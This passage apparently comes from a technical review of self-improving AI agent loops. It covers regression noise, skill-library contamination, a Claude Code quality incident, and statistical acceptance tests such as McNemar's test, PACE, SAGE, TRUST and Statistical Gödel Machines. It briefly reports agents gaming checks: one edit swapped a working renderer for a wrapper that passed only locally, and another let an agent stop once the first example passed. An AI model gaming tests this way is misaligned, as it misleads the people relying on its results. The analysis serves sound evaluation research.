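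The logs include examples of lost abilities. In one banking task, a customer wants to open a checking account and a savings account and transfer funds. The starting agent completed this task in five of eight runs. AHE's agent failed all eight, and in the run that Wang and colleagues inspected, it stopped after opening the checking account. In a graphics task, GEPA's agent replaced a working renderer with a wrapper that relied on a file in its own workspace. The image matched locally, but the program failed in the grader's isolated environment, and the number of successful runs fell from six to one.

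Wang and colleagues chose these cases because they had the largest swings in each comparison. Among nearly 1,500 pairs of task results, some large swings would occur by chance. Comparing one failed run with one successful run also can't show that the edit caused the difference.

Eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable also cost more per trial than the agents they started from. HyperAgents' Codex agent for Terminal-Bench 2 gained 2.7 points but cost 25% more, $1.11 instead of $0.89. The three cheaper agents all used MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench 2, where AHE gained 4.4 points and cut the cost by 17%. An agent that costs more per trial can still cost less overall if it needs fewer runs. On τ³-Banking, AHE's MiniSWE agent cost 14% more per trial but covered 56.7% of the tasks in four runs, for about $3.60 per task. The starting agent covered 54.6% in eight runs, for about $6.20 per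 task.

### What an unchanged agent loses

All sixteen final agents lost tasks, but an unedited agent would also lose tasks between two runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 50 tasks, each task has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of succeeding in the first run and failing in the second. The second run will therefore show about 4.5 losses on average, along with 4.5 gains. Someone who mistook the second run for a new version would conclude that it had lost a tenth of the tasks the old one could do.

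Under these conditions, an acceptance rule that forbids any loss would reject an exact copy of the incumbent about 99% of the time, because the chance of no losses is 0.91⁵⁰, or just under 1%. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) therefore allows a candidate to fail up to 0.5% of the cases that the incumbent gets right. The paper simulates a credit-screening system with random errors in 2% of cases and no language model. Even there, the tolerance was sometimes too strict, and in the hardest setting it blocked the correct repair in half of the runs.

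The obvious control is to run the incumbent agent again and count the tasks it solved the first time but not the second. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their stability check compares the first four runs with the last four, and on τ³-Banking some of the overall changes differed in direction between the two halves. A rough version of the control is possible because they report how many tasks each starting agent had solved at least once as the number of runs grew. On τ³-Banking, the unedited MiniSWE agent solved 45 tasks at least once in its first four runs and 53 in all eight, so the last four runs added eight tasks without any change to the agent. Since the order of the runs is arbitrary, one would expect about as many tasks to be lost as gained between one set of four runs and another.

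| Benchmark and harness | Tasks added by runs 5–8 of the unedited agent | Tasks gained by the four final agents | Tasks lost by the four final agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, MiniSWE | 8 | 7 to 15 | 4 to 10 |
| τ³-Banking, Codex | 6 | 6 to 12 | 2 to 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

The sixteen agents lost 79 tasks in total. The total would be 80 if each had lost as many tasks as its unedited starting agent appears to lose between one half of its runs and the other. This benchmark is crude, because comparing eight runs with eight could give a different number than comparing four with four, but it means the number of losses is no evidence that the edits broke anything. The 106 gained tasks are more than reruns would explain, and so are some of the reliability gains. Five of the eleven reliability gains, including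 the 5.2-point gain, exceed two standard errors, judging by the spread between the eight runs. The agent with the 5.2-point gain probably did become more reliable on these tasks, but its ten lost tasks may be mostly noise.

Real losses may still be common. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) sampled answers repeatedly from old and new versions of two small language models and counted only changes too large to be noise. Accuracy changed reliably on about 21% of the questions between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions. It rose on some questions and fell on others, and the gain in average accuracy was what remained after these changes partly cancelled out. Sampling only one answer per question would have missed 42% of the reliable changes. These models were retrained, though, and adding a paragraph to a prompt may well change less.

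This control matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that operates a computer received identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks, so even one loss on those tasks is informative. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged small coding agent eight times on 128 programming tasks. It never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. A failure on one of those 35 would therefore mean little, but a failure on one of the ten would be strong evidence of a regression.

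Running the incumbent alongside the candidate takes more runs than reusing the incumbent's stored results, but it avoids mistaking luck for a change in ability. *GRASP* (2026) tests each new skill on a mix of tasks that the agent passed earlier and tasks that it failed, with a strict limit on regressions. The passed tasks can reveal losses, and the failed tasks can reveal gains. But a task that the agent solves half the time may have landed in the passed group by luck. An unchanged agent would then fail it half the time when retested, which would look like a regression from the stored result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found this pattern in repeated runs, where scores tended to fall on tasks with a recorded success and rise on tasks with a recorded failure.

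The correction itself is a subtraction:

excess losses = losses of the candidate against the incumbent − losses of the incumbent against itself.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) uses the same idea to measure how many answers change when a question-answering system receives a different collection of documents. On 400 questions from one dataset, the share of answers that differed was 10.25 percentage points higher between collections than between two runs with the same collection. Nearly all of this increase came from 40 questions where the answer stayed the same on repeated runs but changed with the documents. For 35 of those 40, the exact-match grader marked every answer wrong with both collections, so a record of wins and losses would have listed them as ties.

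Repeat tests have to rerun the agent from start to finish. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), an agent attempted the same task twice with no change to its workflow. It finished the first time and won all six comparisons with a reference agent, but the second time it got stuck in a loop and lost all six. Judging one result six times gives a good estimate of that result's quality, but no information about how the next run will go.

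A reliable comparison can require many repeats. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compared an agent that edits itself with its unchanged version, first using eight random starting conditions per task. Almost all the differences between tasks were noise. A second test with 48 new conditions per task found that the edit raised the completion rate from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points for the gain.

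### How losses add up over many edits

Small losses can add up over successive edits even if each one is within the allowed limit. Suppose an acceptance rule requires a higher average and lets no category of tasks fall more than 5 points below the current agent's score. An edit that lowers one category by 5 points and raises another by more passes. The next edit is then compared with the lowered score, so it can lower the category by another 5 points. After ten accepted edits, the category can be 50 points below where it started.

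Hamm and Zhang prove that this can happen even with perfectly accurate scores. They propose comparing each category's score with a fixed reference, called an anchor. A start anchor is the category's score in the original version, and a record anchor is the best score it has reached so far. With either anchor, a category's total loss stays within the tolerance plus estimation error, no matter how many edits the loop accepts. In simulations where edits often helped one category at another's expense, between 20% and 58% of the runs that compared only with the incumbent lost more than 20 points in some category, compared with fewer than 1% of the runs that used either anchor.

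They also had a small Qwen model rewrite a prompt shared by six kinds of exercises, such as arithmetic and simple geometry. In 30 runs, edits were accepted based only on the average score. In 13 of those runs, the prompt in use at some point scored more than 20 points lower in some category than the starting prompt had. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Each category had 500 test questions, so noise can't explain falls of this size. None of the 30 final prompts had such a loss, because later edits had repaired it. Comparing only the first and last versions would therefore have missed all 13 cases, which matters if people use the agent while the loop is running.

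No run with a start or record anchor had such a loss, but neither did any of the 15 runs that checked categories against the incumbent. Each run accepted only about four edits, which gave losses little chance to accumulate, so the evidence for gradual decline comes from the proof and the simulations. The loop also gained more without the anchors, averaging 44 points, about 6 more than with the start anchor and 10 more than with the record anchor.

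Skill libraries can decline in another way, because old skills influence new ones. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that writes down new skills after each round of tasks and reads all its earlier skills while doing so. They distinguish three levels of what they call contamination:

- Individual contamination: one skill lowers the success rate by itself.
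- Combinatorial contamination: two skills are harmless separately but conflict when the agent reads both.
- Systemic contamination: as the library grows, performance rises to a peak and then falls.

Shang and colleagues' agent started with three hand-written skills and a 46% success rate on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. When it kept every new skill, the rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, with 105 skills, then fell to 50% in the fifth, with 179. The researchers identified and deleted eight harmful skills, but the rate recovered only about 2 of the 12 points it had lost. When they also deleted everything derived from those skills, the total recovery was nearly 7 points. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program git had led to two further skills, for merging and rebasing, which kept causing failures after the original was deleted.

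Shang and colleagues conclude that a loop has to check skills before the agent can read them. In their system, a new skill must pass three tests. A program checks its format, a replay on 14 separate tasks checks that adding it does not lower the success rate, and a language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The system then builds the active library from the skills that pass. It starts with none, repeatedly adds the skill that most improves joint performance on the 14 tasks, and stops when no further skill helps.

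With these checks, the success rate rose in every round, from 52% to 72%, and the final library had 37 skills. The rate reached 62% without the replay and 64% without the joint selection. The result without joint selection supports the idea of combinatorial contamination, since the extra skills had all passed the individual tests. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), removing the limit on regressions also lowered the final test scores in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, by 6.4 points on average.

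The case for contamination is plausible but not yet strong. Shang and colleagues measured the rise and fall on the same 50 tasks that produced the skills, and the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. They argue that the different shapes of the two curves are better evidence than any single round. But the curves appear to come from one run of each system, and runs of the same loop can end several points apart. The replay used only 14 tasks, so each task changes the score by 7 points. On 25 tasks that neither the skills nor the checks had used, the checked library raised success from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks. Even the unchecked library helped on a separate benchmark of 200 short command-line tasks, where the three original skills scored 57.5%, the unchecked library 65.5%, and the checked library 69.0%.

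The number of skills may also have caused part of the decline, because deleting a skill's descendants shortens the library as well as removing contamination. Deleting individual skills can't undo the contamination, which Shang and colleagues call irreversible, but a loop that had saved its third-round library could go back to it.

### A product that got worse after passing its tests

Experienced developers also miss regressions. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to the system around the model.

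One was a new line in the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had found no regressions, so Anthropic released the line on April 16. While investigating the complaints, its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The company does not name the evaluations in either set or give their sizes. A 3% drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, but this is less likely because it appeared with both models.

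The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. The harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. As a result, the agent no longer had a record of why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use at Anthropic. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. A record of wins and losses can't show a regression in a situation that none of the tasks include.

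Anthropic had detected the loss in quality before it made the third change. On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning because its evaluations showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

Because the three changes affected different users at different times, at first the complaints looked like normal variation and the evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release more gradually any change that might lower quality.

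### "No significant drop" and "no large drop"

A report of no regressions may mean only that the test did not detect one. Suppose a candidate and the incumbent each attempt 100 tasks once, and the candidate has 8 wins, 12 losses and 80 ties. Its average is 4 points lower. The standard error of this difference is about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −13 to +5. A loop that rejects only statistically significant drops would accept the candidate, even though the data are compatible with a loss of 12 points. Such a rule also favors testing on fewer tasks, because that makes any drop less likely to reach significance.

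A non-inferiority test, a method familiar from clinical trials, reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin ε, the largest loss that would be acceptable. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, apply the method to agent updates. If Δ is the candidate's true quality minus the incumbent's, the test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptable,

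H₀: Δ ≤ −ε,

and the loop accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this. With a margin of 3 points, the candidate above fails, because its interval extends far below −3. Running fewer tasks would widen the interval and make passing harder.

The stronger conclusion takes more data. Assume that the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and that their results differ on 20% of task runs, as above. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss at the 5% level, a tester needs about (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.03², or 1,370 runs of each version. Nguyen measured the effects of four small differences in how prompts reached a coding agent. No change in the success rate was detectable, but even with 4,620 runs on 231 tasks, the intervals allowed for a drop of up to 5.1 points. Nguyen therefore reports that "no difference was detected" and does not call the versions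 equal.

Gao and colleagues built their test into a loop called TRUST and tried it with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. In a loop that accepted any update with a higher score, 45.6% of accepted updates were no better than the version they replaced, compared with 2.8% with TRUST. On average, the largest drop from an earlier peak shrank from 5.0 points to 0.05. TRUST's scores still improved, and they ended higher than those of the other statistical acceptance rules in the comparison.

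TRUST applies its margin to the average score, so a candidate can pass even if its score in one category falls sharply. TRUST also compares each candidate with the current version, so losses just inside the margin could add up over several updates, as they do with Hamm and Zhang's incumbent comparison. A loop can prevent both problems by testing each category against its starting score, but each category then needs enough runs of its own. With ten categories and the 3-point margin above, that comes to about 13,700 runs of each version.

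## Statistical tests for accepting a change

Most loops accept a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version. Gao and colleagues describe a loop that was improving an agent for programming problems. In round 17, the proposer suggested that the agent finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. With this change, the agent's score rose on four of the 40 validation problems and fell on two. The average went up from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the loop accepted the change. On 300 separate problems, the change lowered the average from 75.1% to 67.0%. One program the agent wrote after the change counted days off only in complete weeks, which gave the right answer for the first example and the wrong one for the second.

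Four improvements against two is weak evidence. A statistical test can measure how weak by giving the probability that a candidate that is no better would do at least this well by chance. The loop accepts the candidate only if this probability is small. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 build such tests into improvement loops. The tests reject nearly all useless changes, but they also reject most small improvements.

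### Hundreds of uncorrected tests

The usual rule is to keep every change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever look positive. An improvement loop does the same thing automatically, and may do it hundreds of times.

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the two get different results on 20% of tasks. On 40 tasks, the candidate will score higher about 43% of the time. If a loop tries 200 such candidates, rerunning the incumbent for each one, and accepts any that score higher, it will accept about 86 of them.

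### Counting wins against losses

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for this kind of comparison in 1947. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so a run of easy tasks can't favour one of them. The test discards the ties and looks only at the discordant tasks, where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each discordant task is at best a fair coin toss for it. With w wins and ℓ losses, the p-value is the chance of getting at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses:

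p = P(Binomial(w + ℓ, ½) ≥ w).

A loop that tolerates a 5% chance of error accepts the candidate if p is below 0.05.

| Wins | Losses | Net gain in tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.004 |

The first row shows the change to the programming agent, with each higher score counted as a win and each lower score as a loss. A candidate that was no better would do this well about a third of the time. A net gain of three tasks is also weak evidence when it comes from 15 wins and 12 losses. Three wins and no losses is stronger evidence, but it still does not pass at the 5% level.

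McNemar's test requires the tester to fix the number of tasks in advance. Someone who computes the p-value after every task and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will get false positives much more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for one. But stopping early is attractive when each task costs several dollars, because a few tasks are often enough to identify a very good or very bad candidate.

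### Testing by betting

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, makes early stopping safe by treating the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate.

1. The loop gives the candidate an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same task.
3. If the candidate wins, the loop multiplies the wealth by 1.5. If it loses, the loop multiplies the wealth by 0.5. A tie changes nothing.
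4. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a candidate with no losses needs eight wins. With one loss it needs ten, and with four losses it needs fifteen. McNemar's test at the 5% level needs only five wins with no losses, or seven with one. The wealth-based test requires more wins because it allows stopping at any time.

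The threshold of 20 comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the wealth changes on average by a factor of at most

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.

In such a game, no rule for when to stop can raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1. If a gambler stops on reaching 20, and the chance of ever getting there is P, the expected wealth is at least 20 × P. Since it can't exceed 1, P is at most 1/20, or 5%. Ville's inequality extends this to any threshold, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Statisticians call a running product like this an e-process.

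The tasks must come in random order. If an edit helps with spreadsheets but harms everything else, and the spreadsheet tasks come first, the wealth could reach 20 before the losses begin.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that answered questions under an editable prompt. The loop compared versions on 40 questions. An accepted change counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on a separate audit of 120 questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large, known improvement. Over five runs, the usual rule accepted about three changes per run. Of these, 42% were false with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model. In every run, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early.

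A second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models chose their words partly at random, as deployed agents do. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit found that 72% to 100% of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest lost none, so many of the false acceptances were harmless. PACE accepted at most about one change per three runs with any of the models.

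In the main experiments, the available gain was either zero or more than 50 points, a difference that any reasonable test could detect easily. McNemar's test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in the first experiment. When ZayxShawn planted a milder defect worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points, while the usual rule recovered all 18 but also produced some false acceptances. Most leads in the agent literature are far smaller than 18 points.

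### Counting a loss as worse than a win

McNemar's test and PACE weight wins and losses equally. The acceptance rule in *SAGE* (September 2026) also protects tasks that the incumbent already solves. A candidate must meet three conditions.

- Its wins must exceed λ times its losses, where λ is 1 or more. With λ = 2, each loss cancels two wins.
- The wins must be statistically reliable. The test is McNemar's, but the coin now comes up heads with probability λ / (1 + λ), the share of wins at which the candidate would only break even.
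- The losses must not exceed a fixed fraction τ of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

The penalty makes the test stricter. With λ = 1, ten wins and one loss give a p-value of 0.006. With λ = 2, the coin lands on heads two-thirds of the time, so the same record gives 0.075 and fails at the 5% level. Eight wins and no losses still pass, with a p-value of 0.039. The cap on losses matters most for big edits. A 5% cap would reject a candidate with 60 wins and 12 losses if the incumbent had solved only 30 tasks.

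*SAGE* compares this rule with SkillOpt's ordinary one on five benchmarks and four models, with the same proposer and budget. Under this rule, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same share in the other. On mathematics problems, spreadsheets and office documents, they broke no solved tasks with any model. Part of this reduction is probably automatic, because the third condition limits the same quantity by rejecting edits that break many solved tasks.

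The final scores are better evidence. They rose in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average, and with one of the models the mathematics score rose from 34.2% to 48.8%. The paper doesn't report variance between runs, which can be large on two of these benchmarks, but the same rule is unlikely to have improved scores all 20 times by chance. A version with the paired comparison but without the statistical test gained 6.2 points, so most of the benefit came from comparing wins and losses task by task. The test added the other 2.5 points.

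### Small gains that the tests miss

PACE's guarantee covers only false acceptances. The test has low power for small real gains, meaning that it often fails to detect them.

Take a candidate that is truly 3 points better than the incumbent, with different results on 20% of tasks. It wins on 11.5% of tasks and loses on 8.5%, so it wins 57.5% of the discordant ones. But PACE's wealth tends to grow only if the share of wins, q, satisfies

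q × ln(1.5) + (1 − q) × ln(0.5) > 0,

which requires q to be above 63%. At 57.5%, the wealth tends to shrink as the test goes on. The candidate can still reach 20 through an early lucky streak, but the chance of this is at most 28%, even with an unlimited supply of tasks. With 40 tasks, about eight would be discordant. The candidate would then have to win all eight, which happens about 1% of the time.

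Betting half the wealth is too much for such a small edge. The best constant bet is 2q − 1, or 15% of the wealth, which multiplies the wealth by 1.15 after a win and 0.85 after a loss. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.0113 per discordant task on average. Wealth reaches 20 after about 265 discordant tasks, or about 1,300 tasks in all. At the SWE-bench price of nearly $6 per task, running both versions would cost roughly $15,000 to confirm one 3-point gain. A tester also doesn't know the size of the gain in advance, and a small bet makes a large gain slow to confirm.

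The number of tasks needed depends heavily on how many results change for reasons unrelated to the edit. If the same 3-point gain came from wins on 4% of tasks and losses on 1%, the candidate would win 80% of the discordant tasks (those where the two versions' results differ), and PACE with its usual bet would need only about 320 tasks. An edit that changes few results is therefore much easier to confirm than one that changes many for the same net gain. Random variation between runs makes every edit appear to change many results.

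### An error budget for the whole run

PACE and SAGE both limit the chance of error in a single comparison. A loop that tests 200 useless candidates at the 5% level may accept up to ten of them on average, and it will almost certainly accept at least one if the actual error rate is close to 5%. When good candidates are rare, most of the accepted changes can be useless. For example, if ten of 200 candidates are real improvements and the test detects 20% of those, the loop accepts on average two good changes and up to 9.5 useless ones, so more than 80% of the accepted changes could be useless.

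The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 200 tests, each candidate must reach a p-value of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which requires twelve wins and no losses in McNemar's test, instead of the five wins needed at 0.05. This correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but many loops have no fixed number of rounds.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use a budget that works for a run of any length. Their version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, SGM, replaces the proof that a change is useful with a statistical test, and limits the chance of making even one false acceptance in the entire run. If test number k has a permitted error of α_k, then

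P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

One suitable choice is α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)), because these terms never add up to more than δ, however long the run continues. The loop must set each α_k and freeze the candidate before it sees the test results. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their α_k, so restarting the program must not reset k. The loop must not be able to edit the component that runs the tests and tracks the budget.

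Later candidates then face a stricter test than earlier ones. The table uses a total budget of 5%. The third column applies McNemar's test. The last two columns come from Wu and colleagues, who calculated the chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of tasks and loses 45%, with at most 512 tasks. They used a fixed bet of 20% of the wealth and compared it with the best test mathematically possible under these limits.

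| Test number | Permitted error | Straight wins needed | Power with the fixed bet | Power of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget, 5% each | 5% | 5 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 6 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 7 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 12 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 16 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting method wastes a lot of statistical power, but no better method could make the fortieth test useful. The error permitted on that test is so small that 512 tasks rarely provide enough evidence to accept a 10-point gain. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a loop with a fixed cap on tasks per test will eventually stop accepting changes, though their bound is far too loose to predict when.

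Whether the protection justifies this loss depends on what the falsely accepted changes do. In simulated runs of 40 rounds where the best changes added 10 points, the run-wide budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. It also reduced the number of good changes accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.3 and the final improvement by three-quarters. When the best changes added 25 points, the budget reduced the final improvement by only about 4%.

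A second experiment tuned a numerical integration program, where the true effect of every change was known. A rule based on only eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM made no such errors and finished with a success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the eight-task rule, but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no errors and finished at the same level as SGM with slightly fewer evaluations. Confirming the changes clearly helped in this case, but SGM's error budget for the whole run added no benefit over testing each candidate separately.

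Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on one real training run, of an image classifier. SGM accepted a lower learning rate, which had 3,941 wins and 954 losses on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. It rejected the next candidate, which had scored 0.43 points better during development but had 401 wins and 405 losses in the test. On other images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. These were two easy decisions, and they don't show how SGM performs over a long run. The paper's current version treats the older image and game-playing experiments as exploratory, because the confidence bounds plotted for several of them don't support accepting the changes that SGM accepted.

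### Margins and the limits of certification

Hamm and Zhang obtain a guarantee for a whole run without a p-value. Their loop accepts a candidate only if its average score leads the incumbent's by a margin larger than the estimation error. Every accepted change then raises the true average with high probability, so the loop can't drift downwards or go around in circles. For a single decision on n tasks with a 5% chance of error, their bound on the estimation error is

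√(2 × ln(40) / n).

The bound is 43 points with 40 tasks, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 8,200 tasks. It is so large because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that two versions of an agent usually agree on most tasks. McNemar's test uses that fact, so it needs far fewer tasks.

Certification also gets harder as an agent improves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* analyses a rule with two requirements: the candidate must gain enough on tasks that the incumbent fails, and its results on the other tasks may change by no more than δ on average. To be safe, the rule assumes that all of this permitted change is loss. For an incumbent with failure rate Z and a combined evaluation error of ε, the rule can't certify any improvement once the incumbent's score reaches

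1 − (1 − Z) × δ − ε.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, δ is 5 points and ε is 6 points. The ceiling is 1 − 0.045 − 0.06 = 0.895, which the agent has already passed, so this rule can't confirm any better candidates that may exist. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, raises the ceiling. The remaining gains are still small, and small gains take more tasks to confirm.

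### Accepting some errors in exchange for more gains

A loop may be able to tolerate a few false acceptances if most of its accepted changes are good. Gao and colleagues' TRUST therefore limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptable, whereas SGM limits the chance of any error. Because TRUST limits a share, each acceptance allows a little more risk. With a limit of 30% over 30 rounds, the permitted error level starts at 1% and by default rises by one percentage point with each accepted update, so it reaches 5% after four. A language model can raise or lower this level before the test if a candidate looks promising or risky, and the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong.

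Much of TRUST's statistical power comes from a generous loss margin. In the main experiments, an update counts as unacceptable only if it is at least 10 points worse than the incumbent. TRUST bets against the hypothesis that the update is unacceptable, so even ties slightly favour the candidate. When Gao and colleagues removed the margin in one setting, TRUST accepted nothing. When they widened it to 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates were no better than the version they replaced. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured results suggest. It only limits the share of accepted updates that lose 10 points or more to 30% on average, and it requires an assumption about the bias from reusing the same tasks.

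The same experiments compared several rules, using 40 validation tasks per decision and five runs for each of six combinations of benchmark and model. The table shows averages across the six combinations.

| Acceptance rule | Improving candidates accepted | Accepted updates that were no better | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 51% | 46% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 8% | 1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 14% | 3% | 24.8 |
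| SGM with a Hoeffding bound | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 |

SGM's result is weak evidence about run-wide budgets, because its Hoeffding bound is as crude as Hamm and Zhang's. On 40 tasks, it requires a lead of 32 points in the first test and 52 points in the thirtieth. With pass-or-fail tasks and the same error levels, McNemar's test would accept a change with three wins and no losses in the first test, and one with eight wins and no losses, a lead of 20 points, in the thirtieth, at the end of the run.

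The usual rule accepted many useless changes but still finished about level with the statistical rules. TRUST's lead over it was 1.2 points, little more than one standard error. PACE missed more than nine in ten of the improving candidates but lost almost nothing as a result, probably because the researchers had planted serious defects in the starting agent, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title in the text. A few large repairs provided most of the gain, and every rule except SGM's accepted them. A loop that depends on many small gains would lose much more by missing so many improvements, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation with 10-point changes.

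The final gains don't show temporary drops in score. Large drops occurred under the usual rule, and PACE avoided them as well as TRUST did.

Few loops have used these tests on long agent tasks, where each comparison is expensive. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM's method in a larger system for repairing software, and includes a statistical test for changes to the harness. Sengupta left that test out of the live runs on 52 SWE-bench tasks because it took too long. In single runs with two strong models, the system solved four and five more tasks than a control version, but those gains came from its other mechanisms, such as checking patches with tests that the model writes.

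## Tracing a gain to the edit or ancestor that produced it

An improvement loop accepts or rejects whole versions of an agent, so when a version contains several edits, its score doesn't show which of them produced a gain. In *DarwinX*, the evolved agent had seven skills that the starting version lacked, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 83.2%, up from 75.5%. Each skill added a form of verification before the agent finished its work. One skill may have produced the whole gain, or some may have helped while others did harm. The paper calls its explanation of the gain exploratory because the search selected the skills together.

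When a gain is credited to the wrong edit, a skill that does nothing can stay in the prompt and take up space, and a harmful skill can remain for many rounds because a good skill's gains hide the harm. The proposer also reads the record of past edits, so errors in that record will lead it to repeat or avoid the wrong edits.

### Two good edits that make a bad pair

Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks within a time limit. Edit A tells it to rerun every test before finishing, and edit B has a second model review the finished work. Each edit catches some mistakes. With both, the agent runs out of time on the longer tasks.

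| Version | True score |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| With A only | 54% |
| With B only | 53% |
| With A and B | 48% |

A loop rejects both edits if it tries them together. If it tries them one at a time, it keeps the first and rejects the second, so their order determines which edit is recorded as harmful. Removing one edit at a time from the combined version is also misleading. The score rises by 5 points without A and by 6 without B, so both look harmful, although each helps on its own.

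Testing all four versions reveals the problem. With S for the score of each version, the interaction between the edits is

I = (S_AB − S₀) − [(S_A − S₀) + (S_B − S₀)].

Here it is −2 − (4 + 3) = −9 points. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects simply add up.

This formula combines four noisy scores, so its variance is twice that of a comparison between two versions. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference therefore takes twice as many runs of each version, with four versions to run instead of two. With 40 tasks and the coin-toss noise used earlier, detecting the 9-point interaction would take about 24 evaluations of each version, or nearly 3,900 task runs in total. Each additional edit doubles the number of combinations, so ten edits give 1,024.

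### Taking improved agents apart

Wang and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind on eight of the sixteen final agents in *Beneath the Surface*. They isolated two groups of changes in each final agent, added each group separately to the starting agent, and ran each resulting agent eight times on every task. In the four τ³-Banking cases, adding both groups produced the complete final agent, so they could compare the starting agent, the agent with each group alone, and the final agent. The table shows the share of successful runs.

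| Method and harness | Starting agent | Interface or adapter changes only | Prompt or skill changes only | Both | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
| AHE, Codex | 30.3% | 29.6% | 34.8% | 36.2% | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| HyperAgents, Codex | 30.3% | 37.2% | 36.5% | 36.9% | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |

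In AHE's MiniSWE agent, nearly all of the gain came from the new prompt. The other group of changes, which altered how the agent sees its tools' output, had almost no effect on its own.

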